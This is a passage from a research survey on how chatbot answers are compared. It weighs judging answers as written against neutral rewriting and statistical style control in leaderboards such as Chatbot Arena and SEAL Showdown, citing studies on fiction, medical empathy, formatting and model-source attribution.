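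## The case for judging answers as written

Chatbot users read answers in the model's own words and layout, but raters who compare neutral versions judge texts that no user will receive. People who want answers judged as written see this mismatch as the main fault of neutral rewriting. A more accurate rewriter would not fix it, because even one that preserved all the content would change the wording and layout.

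A little notation makes the objection more exact. Let q(A) be how well answer A serves the person who asked, and r(A) the rewritten version of A. Votes on the rewritten pair are evidence about

q(r(A)) − q(r(B))

but anyone choosing between the two models needs to know

q(A) − q(B)

Votes on the rewritten answers are a good guide only if the answer that is better after rewriting is usually also better as written. This is true in the example of the discounted coat, where B's price is wrong in both versions. But suppose A describes a repair completely in one dense paragraph, while B leaves out a minor step and is easy to follow. A should win once both are rewritten to read equally well, although most people would get more of the repair done with B as written.

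An evaluator could give users the rewritten answers too, so that the votes would apply to what people use, a model with a rewriter attached. This might suit a service that only looks up facts, but someone who asked for a birthday poem would not want it rewritten in a neutral style.

Supporters of judging answers as written make two claims about presentation that need different evidence. The first is that presentation has value in itself. People read a poem partly for its sound, so their preferences are direct evidence of how good it is. The second is that presentation helps readers understand or act. Preferences alone can't establish this, because people may like a layout that teaches them nothing. Researchers have to measure what readers learned or did.

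### Fiction and poetry

A neutral rewrite of a short story could keep the plot and lose the narrator's voice, the rhythm of the sentences and most of the jokes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of texts for testing whether automated judges can recognize good writing when neither of the two texts they compare has obvious mistakes. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, in genres from poetry and fiction to advertising and eulogies. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, had factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for work fit to publish and 2 for competent but predictable writing.

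A pair entered the collection only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,800 pairs, two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. Reward models that output only a score picked the annotators' favorite 52.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges did so 53.9% of the time, both close to chance. One reward model that wrote out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two other such models reached only 57% and 63%.

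The scoring guide is as relevant to neutral rewriting as the results are. Under the guide, a text gets only 1 point if it follows a rigid template, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. Rewriting two stories into one standard format could therefore lower their scores from 3 and 2 to 1 each, leaving raters little basis for choosing between them.

WritingPreferenceBench does not isolate style completely. Its annotators rewarded original ideas, which are content, as well as elegant sentences. The length matching was also loose, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. The reward models' poor scores are a problem for both sides. Most reward models learn from preferences between answers that nobody has rewritten, and this evidently taught these models little about good writing.

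Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came closer to holding content constant. They gave trained writers and chatbots the same detailed instructions about what an excerpt of up to 450 words should contain. Each excerpt had to imitate the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 expert readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

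When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the AI excerpt for its writing quality about 27% of the time, judging from the published odds ratio of 0.13. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the figure rose to 58% among experts and from about 57% to 70% among general readers. The comparison is inexact because the extra training covered only one of the three chatbots and 30 of the authors. But the content instructions were the same for everyone, so most of the change probably came from the prose.

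The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the experts scored 0.41 for writing quality before the extra training, and the general readers scored 0.08. Judgments of fiction as written therefore depend a good deal on who is reading.

Changing only a poem's form can change how raters judge it. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) describes a test with 40 sets of three poems, each with one poem by a person, one by GPT-5.2, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on form, such as length, rhythm and line endings. Five specialists in Korean literature ranked the poems in each set by how naturally they read as human work, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. Out of a possible 80 points, the unguided poems averaged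 26.2, the guided ones 45.0 and the human ones 48.8. The specialists were not ranking the poems by quality, but a neutral version that ran the lines together would have removed much of the difference between the two groups of AI poems.

A language model may also be a poor choice for rewriting verse. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), human experts gave Gemma's poems an average of 4.56 for keeping to the theme but only 1.72 for following the rules of the verse form. Language models that judged the same poems overlooked the broken rules. A rewriter with the same weakness could spoil a poem's meter, and an automated check might miss it.

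### Tutoring and explanation

A tutor explaining fractions to a nine-year-old might start with a pizza, hold back the definition and ask a question before giving the answer. Rewriting this as standard expository prose could keep every fact and still produce something the child can't use, because the choice and order of the examples are a large part of what the tutor contributes.

There is good evidence that wording affects understanding, although it comes from reading rather than tutoring. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomized Google study in which 4,563 people read either original texts or versions that a language model had simplified with as little loss of information as possible. The 31 texts came from fields such as law, finance and medical research. In multiple-choice tests, readers of the simplified versions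 did about 4% better overall. They still did better when they could not look back at the text, although both groups then scored lower.

Supporters of rewriting can also cite this result, since a rewriter made the texts clearer. But a rewriter that simplifies both answers before a vote hides which model's answer was originally clear. If a ten-year-old asks a question, and one model writes for a child while the other writes for a graduate student, raters who see the simplified versions will find both clear and may well call a tie.

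### Medical advice and emotional support

A neutral rewriter would probably cut the sympathy first from a reply to a worried patient. Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this change in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*. They showed 80 students static mock-ups of a medical chatbot. Some replies acknowledged the user's worry and offered reassurance, while others gave the same medical information and steps without the sympathy. The students trusted the sympathetic versions more and were more willing to use them. Both effects were very large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of about 0.75.

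The same experiment shows why trust is a weak measure of quality. Ouyang and colleagues also varied the chatbot's picture, from an abstract icon to a real human face, and this affected trust even more (effect size 0.90), although a picture can't make medical advice more reliable. The students also only imagined that they needed a consultation, so they had no decision to get right or wrong.

Comparisons of real replies don't separate tone from substance. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports that people rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions above physicians' answers for empathy, quality and trust. ChatGPT's answers were more validating and less hurried, but they also contained more biomedical information, so the ratings may partly reflect better content. In Australia, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, asked 275 people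 to compare an AI summary of a medical consultation with a clinician's. They strongly preferred the AI summary for quality, empathy and usefulness, and were barely better than chance at identifying it. Because the study used only one pair of summaries, the result may partly reflect that clinician's prose.

How warm an answer seems depends partly on who people think wrote it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarizes nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathic when the researchers attributed them to humans. Raters who see anonymous answers, whether rewritten or not, may therefore react differently from a user who knows that a chatbot is replying.

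Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, ran the reverse of neutral rewriting. They took 163 messages from prostate cancer patients, with physicians' replies that averaged only 66 words, and had language models edit the replies to add warmth. To check the facts, they measured two proportions:

- **Fact-recall:** the share of medical facts in the original reply that the edited reply still contains.
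- **Fact-precision:** the share of medical facts in the edited reply that the original supports.

The edited replies came across as more empathic than the originals and preserved the facts better than replies that a model wrote from scratch. The two measures of fact preservation exclude sympathy by design. In "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2", only the PSA blood test result counts as a fact. A neutral rewriter could therefore delete every kind word in a reply and still score 100% on both measures. Evaluators who use such measures need another way to detect when a rewrite has removed sympathy from a reply to a frightened patient.

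Whether kind words help a patient depends on whether the advice is right. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, warn that warmth may make wrong advice harder to reject. They propose an experiment in which people receive correct and incorrect advice, each in both empathic and neutral wording, and make a judgment before and after reading it. If warmth improves understanding, people should accept more of the correct advice and reject more of the incorrect advice. If it only persuades them, they may accept more of both. People could give high trust ratings in either case. The case for keeping warmth is much simpler when a bereaved person wants comfort and has no decision to make, because warmth is then most of what the answer offers.

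### Instructions and code

Layout can prevent mistakes. A numbered list helps a cook return to the right place in a recipe without skipping a step. Formatting matters even more for code. If a rewriter describes a command in prose, the user has nothing to paste, and changing straight quotation marks to curly ones can stop the command from working.

Experiments on layout and comprehension have found fairly small effects. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) compared several formats for companies' privacy policies. Average comprehension scores ranged only from 72.7% to 78.1%. In scrollytelling, the material unfolds as the reader scrolls. A "nutrition label", modeled on the panel on food packaging, scored 2.5 percentage points higher than scrollytelling, and no other format reliably improved on it. Scores depended far more on whose policy people were reading.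 The odds of a correct answer were nearly five times as high for TikTok's policy as for OpenAI's.

Layout may also save effort without changing what people understand. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read the reasoning of several AI models in three formats: a debate transcript, a list of 12 separate attempts with a tally of votes, and a graph of the main lines of argument. Their comprehension scores were similar, at 79%, 82% and 82%, but they rated the graph 0.9 points lower for effort than the list on a five-point scale. The study was too small to rule out modest differences in understanding, and the formats did not contain exactly the same material.

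These results suggest that the strong preference for structured answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured may have more to do with ease than with comprehension. Ease still matters to someone who reads 20 answers a day. Neither experiment asked people to follow instructions or run code, though, the tasks in which a bad layout is most likely to cause an error.

### Prompts that call for a style

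Some prompts call for one style of answer rather than another. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test from 1,097 such tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which it would be the most suitable of the four.

One task is to explain what "armed robbery" means. In one prompt, the user is preparing legal documents for a criminal case and needs a precise definition, so a short, formal answer is best. In another, the user has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop, so a long, chatty answer with examples is best. If a rewriter put both answers into the same register, they would be nearly interchangeable, and raters could no longer tell which model had suited its answer to the audience.

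Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of reward models and scoring methods. The best combination for comparing pairs chose the suitable answer 69.97% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and the best for picking one answer out of four was right 49.27% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Rewording a prompt without changing what it asked for often changed the ranking. The model that did best on pairs kept all four answers in the same order across three wordings in only 58% of cases.

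The test has two weaknesses as evidence about style. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and the answer counted as right is the one the prompt was written to fit. No real user confirmed the choice. The answers also differ in content. The one for teenagers explains that even a toy gun can count as a weapon, a point the legal definition omits. The benchmark does show that a prompt can require a style without naming one, so searching for phrases like "in the style of" won't find every prompt that requires one.

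Showing the rewriter the prompt may improve its rewrites. In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Yerukola, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had language models change the style of sentences with and without the surrounding text. People found the rewrites made with context more natural and closer to the intended meaning. But if the prompt asks for an answer for teenagers, a rewriter that sees it may adapt both answers to them, and so supply the skill that the comparison was supposed to test.

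### Judging content and presentation separately

People who favor rewriting can reasonably reply that raters can judge the content on neutral versions while a second group judges the presentation on the originals. The developer can then decide how much weight to give each result. This takes about twice as many judgments, but the developer learns whether a model lost because its answers were wrong or because they were hard to read.

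Evaluators already judge structure and content separately. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes 164 survey papers that people ranked once for structure and once for content. It also includes 640 research reports, collected as Word documents because an existing collection stored its reports as plain text and had lost the tables, figures and layout. Anyone who wants to judge presentation separately also has to keep the original files.

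The categories that raters judge need careful definitions. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which readers compare scientific texts for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Its definition of trustworthiness covers both how clear and how reliable the arguments are, so a vote on trustworthiness could be about either the prose or the science.

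Scoring content and presentation separately works best when good presentation is worth about the same whatever the content. Medical advice does not meet this condition. Suppose a warm reply wrongly tells a man with a heart attack that he has indigestion, and scores 2 out of 10 for content and 9 for presentation. A curt reply that tells him to call an ambulance scores 9 for content and 2 for presentation. If the developer weights the scores equally, the replies tie, although the warmth of the wrong one makes it more dangerous. The developer can avoid this by counting presentation only for answers whose content meets a minimum standard.

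No such rule helps if the content can't be separated from the wording. Rewriting a joke in a neutral style removes the humor raters are supposed to assess, and paraphrasing a poem produces a different work. Tutoring has this problem in part. Raters can check the facts in a neutral version, but if the explanation depends on when an example appears, they have to read it in its original order.

### A test for sorting tasks

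An evaluator can sort tasks by imagining a plain version of a good answer, with every claim, step and hedge intact, and asking two questions:

1. Would the plain version serve the user just as well? If so, raters can compare rewritten answers.
2. If not, could an editor who had seen only the plain version put back what was missing? If so, raters can judge content and presentation separately. Otherwise, they should judge the answers as written.

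Suppose a user asks how many days there are from March 3 to April 20. One answer is "48 days", and another gives the same number under a bold heading, with a table of the days in each month. A plain sentence with the number and the calculation would serve the user as well as the table, so rewriting does no harm here, and it stops raters from preferring an answer because of its table.

Next, a driver at the side of the road asks how to change a flat tire. A plain paragraph would be harder to follow than a numbered list, and the driver might jack up the car before loosening the wheel nuts. But any competent editor could restore the numbering and move the instruction about the nuts to the front, so raters can check the steps on neutral versions. The best way to judge the presentation would be to have people change a tire using each original answer and count their mistakes.

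A user might ask for a toast for their sister's wedding that mentions how she taught them to swim. A neutral rewrite of the answer would report that the sister gave swimming lessons and that the speaker wishes the couple well. An editor couldn't recover the original toast from that version and would have to write a new one, so raters should read the original.

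## The case for correcting for style statistically

With style control, raters read every answer as the model wrote it, and analysts correct for style afterwards in the formula that turns votes into scores.

### Adding style to the formula

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, a − b. In August 2024 LMSYS added four terms, for length, lists, headers and bold type:

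P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature. Each g is that feature's weight, which is the same for every model and vote. The analyst chooses the scores and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable. To estimate the result if the two styles were equal, the analyst sets every z to zero, which leaves the ordinary formula with new values of a and b.

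LMSYS counts length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and expresses the difference as a proportion:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

The result lies between −1 and 1. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The same formula applies to lists, headers and bold type.

Dubois and colleagues had already used this technique on language models in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which LMSYS cites, to correct an automatic evaluation for length. They divided the length difference by its standard deviation and then applied the function tanh, which levels off, so a gap of three standard deviations counts only slightly more than a gap of two.

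An invented example with two models shows how the fit separates style from strength. Suppose A wins 60 votes in 100 when its answer is longer than B's, and 50 in 100 when it is shorter by the same proportion. The totals inside the formula's inner brackets are then 0.405 and 0. Their midpoint, about 0.2, is A's lead over B, and length adds or subtracts another 0.2. With answers of equal length, A should win about 55 votes in 100. If A's answer were always longer by the same proportion, the fit could not separate A's strength from the effect of length using these votes alone, and would have to estimate the weight on length from other pairs of models.

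### One pair worked through

LMSYS published the weights for three versions of the model:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS also normalizes each difference before fitting, but its post doesn't define this step. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so that each weight measures the effect of a typical difference. The following example assumes that method.

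Say model A is slightly weaker than model B, with a − b = −0.1, or about 17 points on Arena's scale. A's answer has 650 tokens and B's has 350, so the length difference is 300 / 1,000 = 0.3. If the standard deviation is also 0.3, the normalized difference is 1. Suppose A's answer is also one standard deviation ahead in lists, headers and bold type. The style terms then add up to 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323.

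With the style terms: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−0.1 + 0.323))) = 0.556

Without them: P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)) = 0.475

A should win about 56 of 100 votes with the answers as they are, but fewer than half if the styles were equal. If every comparison between these two models were like this one, A would rank about 39 points ahead without style control and 17 points behind with it.

Length accounts for about three-quarters of the style effect in this example, and LMSYS calls it the dominant factor. The estimate of the total style effect is probably more reliable than the estimates for each feature, because long answers also tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

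### The rankings of August 2024

Style control moved some models a long way on Chatbot Arena's overall list, where several models can share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
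| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared sixth place with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini. Afterwards, it ranked seven places above GPT-4o-mini and fourteen above Grok-2-mini. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially.

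Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control, although length has the largest weight. How far a model moves depends on its style as well as the weights, so a model that used little formatting could gain a lot from a small correction.

LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini scored so well and Claude ranked so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. The corrected ranking is plausible because it fits that experience better. But LMSYS didn't check either ranking against questions with known answers, and users' impressions of a model may also depend on style.

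### Tone, emoji and Llama 4 Maverick

A model can also win votes with a style that nobody has measured. In April 2025, users questioned the Arena results of Meta's new Llama 4 models. Arena replied that Meta had submitted a version customized "to optimize for human preference", Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version of Maverick. On Arena's November 2026 list, that version ranks 260th of 427, a few places below Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model.

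Two weeks after that reply, Arena added emoji and tone to its style features. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose noticeably.

Before any correction for the models' strength, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to some users asking for abuse with prompts such as "Roast me".

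Those prompts make it hard to treat tone as style. Someone who asks for a roast wants an insulting answer, so an analyst who corrects for the insults takes away credit for doing what the user asked. Arena had instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages when classifying tone, so its classifications couldn't account for such requests. LMSYS suggested that analysts could even control for words associated with refusals, but whether a chatbot refuses a request is surely part of the content.

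If tone wins votes and the formula has no term for it, the model's score includes the effect of tone, and the developer can benefit. Analysts can add a term once they notice, but by then developers may have found another stylistic habit that wins votes. Arena also tightened its rules. As of April 2026, a developer that tests a model before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs.

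### How Arena's rankings stand now

Style control was probably the default on Arena's text ranking by August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July of that year, gives no date for the change. But on August 26, Arena announced that its ranking of search-based chatbots would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, because style had different effects there. This implies that Arena was already using style control by default elsewhere.

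Arena now publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The main site seems to show the style-controlled ranking for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data, and Arena's staff then updated the data.

If the November 2026 scores are style-controlled, they predict votes between answers of equal style, so a model's share of the actual votes could be higher or lower than its score predicts.

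Arena has since used the same method for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Rewriting the answers would not correct the preference for the left side.

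### Length, formatting and waiting time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies style control to votes from a chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers to the same message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model, with the names hidden. Users can decline the comparison before they see the answers. About 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, so the votes come mostly from casual users.

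Length was strongly associated with winning. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI controlled for length, markdown formatting and loading time. It measured length as the difference in tokens instead of a proportion, so a 20-token gap counts the same whether the two answers are short or long.

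With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The length control alone moved Gemini to fourth. Scale AI reports that Gemini models wrote the longest answers.

Controlling for formatting is particularly well justified here because OpenAI's o3 often returned answers without markdown, so users saw plain text. Correcting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but it fell back to ninth when Scale AI added the other controls.

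The control for loading time is harder to defend. Users tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale AI suggests that they may take a wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models do work through a problem before answering, and Scale AI found that this helped on difficult prompts. When it controlled only for loading time, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. Part of that drop may fairly correct for users mistaking a wait for careful thought, but part may come from removing credit for answers that thinking improved.

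### When better answers are longer

Length raises the same problem. ascl1u, a blogger who analyzed 140,000 Arena votes, worried that longer answers might appear to win more often only because stronger models write more. Style control corrects for much of this because its formula includes a separate term for each model's overall strength. But it can't separate the effect of length from that of quality when a single model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones.

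Suppose models A and B answer 200 questions. On 100 easy ones, their answers are equally long and equally good, and each model wins half the votes. On 100 hard ones, A writes out its working, which makes its answers longer and more often correct, and it wins 70 votes. The raters care only about correctness, so A deserves its 120 wins out of 200. But style control based on these votes would rate the models equal, because they tie when their answers are the same length, and would attribute A's 20 extra wins to length. On a real leaderboard, the same length weight applies to every model, so the correction would usually remove only part of such a lead.

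LMSYS estimated that, on Arena, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equal models. Prolific estimated 49% for the same length advantage, after allowing for how well each answer achieved the user's goal. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o padded answers without adding much content, and most people chose the shorter version. The three studies used different models and raters, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the most likely explanation is that much of Arena's length weight reflects the useful things that longer answers contain.

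The same comparison suggests that Arena may correct too little for formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for structured answers in controlled pairs, but LMSYS's weights for lists, headers and bold type are small when the model also includes length. If long answers are usually formatted, the weight for length may include some of the effect of formatting.

### Adjusting the votes or rewriting the text

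Analysts can change or remove a style correction without collecting new votes. They can apply a new correction to votes from previous years, as Arena did with tone, and publish the rankings with and without it. LMArena, as Arena was called in 2025, released the code for its style-controlled rankings, so outsiders can try other features on its public data. Rewriting requires new votes for every change of method. If a rewriter has deleted a warning, no later analysis can show how raters would have reacted to it.

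Unlike style control, rewriting may remove features that are hard to count, such as a model's habitual phrases or sentence rhythm, without anyone having listed them. Rewriting also produces a separate verdict on each pair, whereas style control can only lower the average benefit a model gets from votes swayed by style. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but a developer training a reward model needs to know which of two particular answers is better.

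Both methods try to recover the verdict that raters would give if styles were equal. Style control succeeds under four assumptions:

1. Analysts have measured every feature of style that sways votes, or the features they missed favor no model.
2. For any two models, the answer with more of a feature is not, on average, better or worse in content for that reason.
3. A given difference in style has the same effect on the odds of winning for every rater and every prompt.
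4. Each model's style varies enough for analysts to estimate the effect without guessing far beyond the data.

For length, the assumption about content is the most likely to fail, for the reasons above. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives limited support for constant weights, which it found fairly stable between April and July 2025. But an average can stay stable while individual raters differ widely, and style presumably matters more when the request is for a poem than for a calculation.

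Rewriting depends on different assumptions:

1. The rewritten answers have no remaining differences in style that raters respond to.
2. The rewriter keeps the content intact, or its mistakes don't favor either side.
3. The common style suits the content of both answers equally well.

The assumption about a common style is easy to overlook because "if styles were equal" doesn't specify which style. The formula for style control treats two bare answers the same as two heavily formatted ones, since both pairs have style differences of zero. But the shared style can strongly affect which answer raters prefer. For example, if two answers compare the prices of six phone plans and one gets a price wrong, raters might spot the mistake if both answers were tables and miss it if both were paragraphs. Rewriting measures preferences in the style the evaluator chose, while style control measures something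 closer to an average over the styles in which models happened to write.

An evaluator could also combine rewriting with statistical correction. LMSYS planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and markdown, because its existing data could establish only a correlation between certain styles and winning. In a small share of comparisons, a program could strip the bold type and headings from one answer, chosen at random. This randomization would rule out differences in content as the explanation for a consistent shift in the votes. Analysts could then use the measured effect to correct the other votes, cast by raters who read the original answers. Length is harder to test this way, for the same reason that rewriters find it hard to equalize.

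## How much style does rewriting remove?

One way to check how much style remains after rewriting is source attribution, which means identifying which model wrote a text from the text alone. If a classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, can still do this with rewritten answers, they have kept something characteristic of the model.

A classifier that can still tell which model wrote a rewritten answer may be relying on content rather than style. For example, one model may usually tell people to see a doctor, while another suggests home remedies. A perfect rewriter would keep this difference, so attribution can stay well above chance even when little style is left.

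### Tracing rewritten answers to their models

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on 1,000 more. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

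GPT-4o mini then rewrote the answers in three ways, and the researchers trained a new classifier on each kind of rewrite. Accuracy was 91.4% after a paraphrase, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after a one-paragraph summary. Translation replaces almost every word, so the classifier must have relied on something else, such as the layout or which points the answers included.

Of the three, the summary is the most like a neutral rewrite that equalizes length, and it made the source hardest to identify. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.1%, which is still nearly three times the rate expected from random guessing. But a summary also discards content, so not all of that drop is due to lost style.

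Instead of rewriting answers, evaluators can ask the competing models to write alike from the start. Sun and colleagues tried this with four smaller models, and nearly all the clues to which model wrote an answer remained. Accuracy at identifying the model, compared with 25% for guessing, was 96.3% with no special instructions, 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text.

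### Which clues survive

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from one model in each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained four classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer, each using a different kind of evidence, and a fifth using all four kinds. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

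GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer in full. The researchers then stripped the paraphrases of formatting, capitalization and punctuation, and cut up to 15 words from each end, where chatbots tend to put stock openings and closings.

| Evidence used by the classifier | Original answers | Full paraphrase | Paraphrase, then stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout and punctuation | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
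| Grammar and vocabulary patterns | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Exact words and letter sequences | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Overall meaning | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Word choice survived best as a clue, even though GPT-4o mini had reworded every answer. A paraphrase has to keep names, technical terms and examples, so some of the surviving words reflect content rather than style. The row for meaning uses an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. The embedding must also carry some style, because accuracy on this row fell when the researchers removed only formatting and the ends of the answers.

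A few lines of code that removed the formatting and trimmed the ends of the original answers, without paraphrasing them, brought the combined classifier down to 71.9%. A full paraphrase by a language model brought it down to the same level, so the two methods hid the source equally well.

The paraphrase was a weak test of neutral rewriting, however, because GPT-4o mini was instructed to preserve tone, formality and the broad arrangement of paragraphs and lists, and to keep the length within about 15% of the original. Neutral rewriting is meant to change most of these. Both studies also used the same small, now old model. A newer model instructed to impose one register would probably remove more style, but neither study shows how much.

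Modarres and colleagues used eight candidates instead of five, a simpler classifier and far fewer training examples, so the lower percentages in their newer study don't mean that models have begun to write more alike.

Attribution also depends on the length and type of answer. When the researchers kept only 50 words of each stripped paraphrase, accuracy was about 22% for the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% for the end. Among unaltered answers, the classifier traced 95% of those that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of those that reworded a supplied passage. When a prompt fixes the content, the model makes fewer choices that a classifier could recognize it by. Closely related models are also harder to tell apart. For two sizes of Llama 3.1, accuracy on stripped paraphrases was 55%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer comparing two versions of its own model may therefore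 have much less style to remove than a public leaderboard does.

### Why expert judges did no better than chance

In the research-idea study by Si and colleagues, expert judges told rewritten AI ideas from rewritten human ones 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. The classifier's similar score of 55.9% on stripped paraphrases was more than four times what guessing would give, because it had eight options.

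A classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers can use differences that few readers would notice. For example, Sun and colleagues found that Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chatbots. But Arena shows raters the models' names after each vote, so regular visitors may come to recognize habits that newcomers would miss.

The proposals' shared template may have helped to hide the source too, since it limited the choices that give a writer away.

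The test was also small, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If experts could identify the source 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 judgments to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Whether the remaining differences move votes

A style difference that reliably identifies the source model may have no effect on a rater's vote. In the formula used to argue for rewriting, presentation contributes w × (s_A − s_B), where s is the amount of some style feature and w is the weight that raters give it. Attribution can show that s_A and s_B still differ after rewriting, but it doesn't measure w. Raters presumably give no weight to the frequency of "the", but they may give a lot to a trace of warmth that the rewriter failed to remove, even if that trace barely helps the classifier identify the model.

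An evaluator can test for this directly by starting with pairs that differ only in style:

1. Take a set of answers and prepare two versions of each, one plain and one polished, with the same claims, steps and hedges.
2. Have one group of raters choose between the two versions as they stand.
3. Run each version separately through the rewriter, and check that the results still have the same content.
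4. Have a second group of raters choose between the rewritten versions.

If the rewriter has removed everything that sways raters, the second group's votes should split evenly. Suppose the polished version wins 65 votes in 100 before rewriting and 55 afterwards. On the Bradley-Terry model's scale, its advantage has fallen from 0.62 to 0.20, so the rewriter has removed about two-thirds of it. The remaining third would still add 35 points to a model's Arena score if the model had that advantage against every rival.

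The second group would have to be fairly large. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split requires about 800 votes, and a 52% preference requires about 5,000. The test also has to use the kinds of style that real models differ in, because a rewriter might remove all the bold type but only about half of a chatty tone.

### Putting both answers in one style for a model judge

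Some experiments have measured how verdicts change when both answers are put in the same style, but the judges were language models. The experiments tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured this bias as how much more often a judge picked its own answer than a panel of other models picked it.

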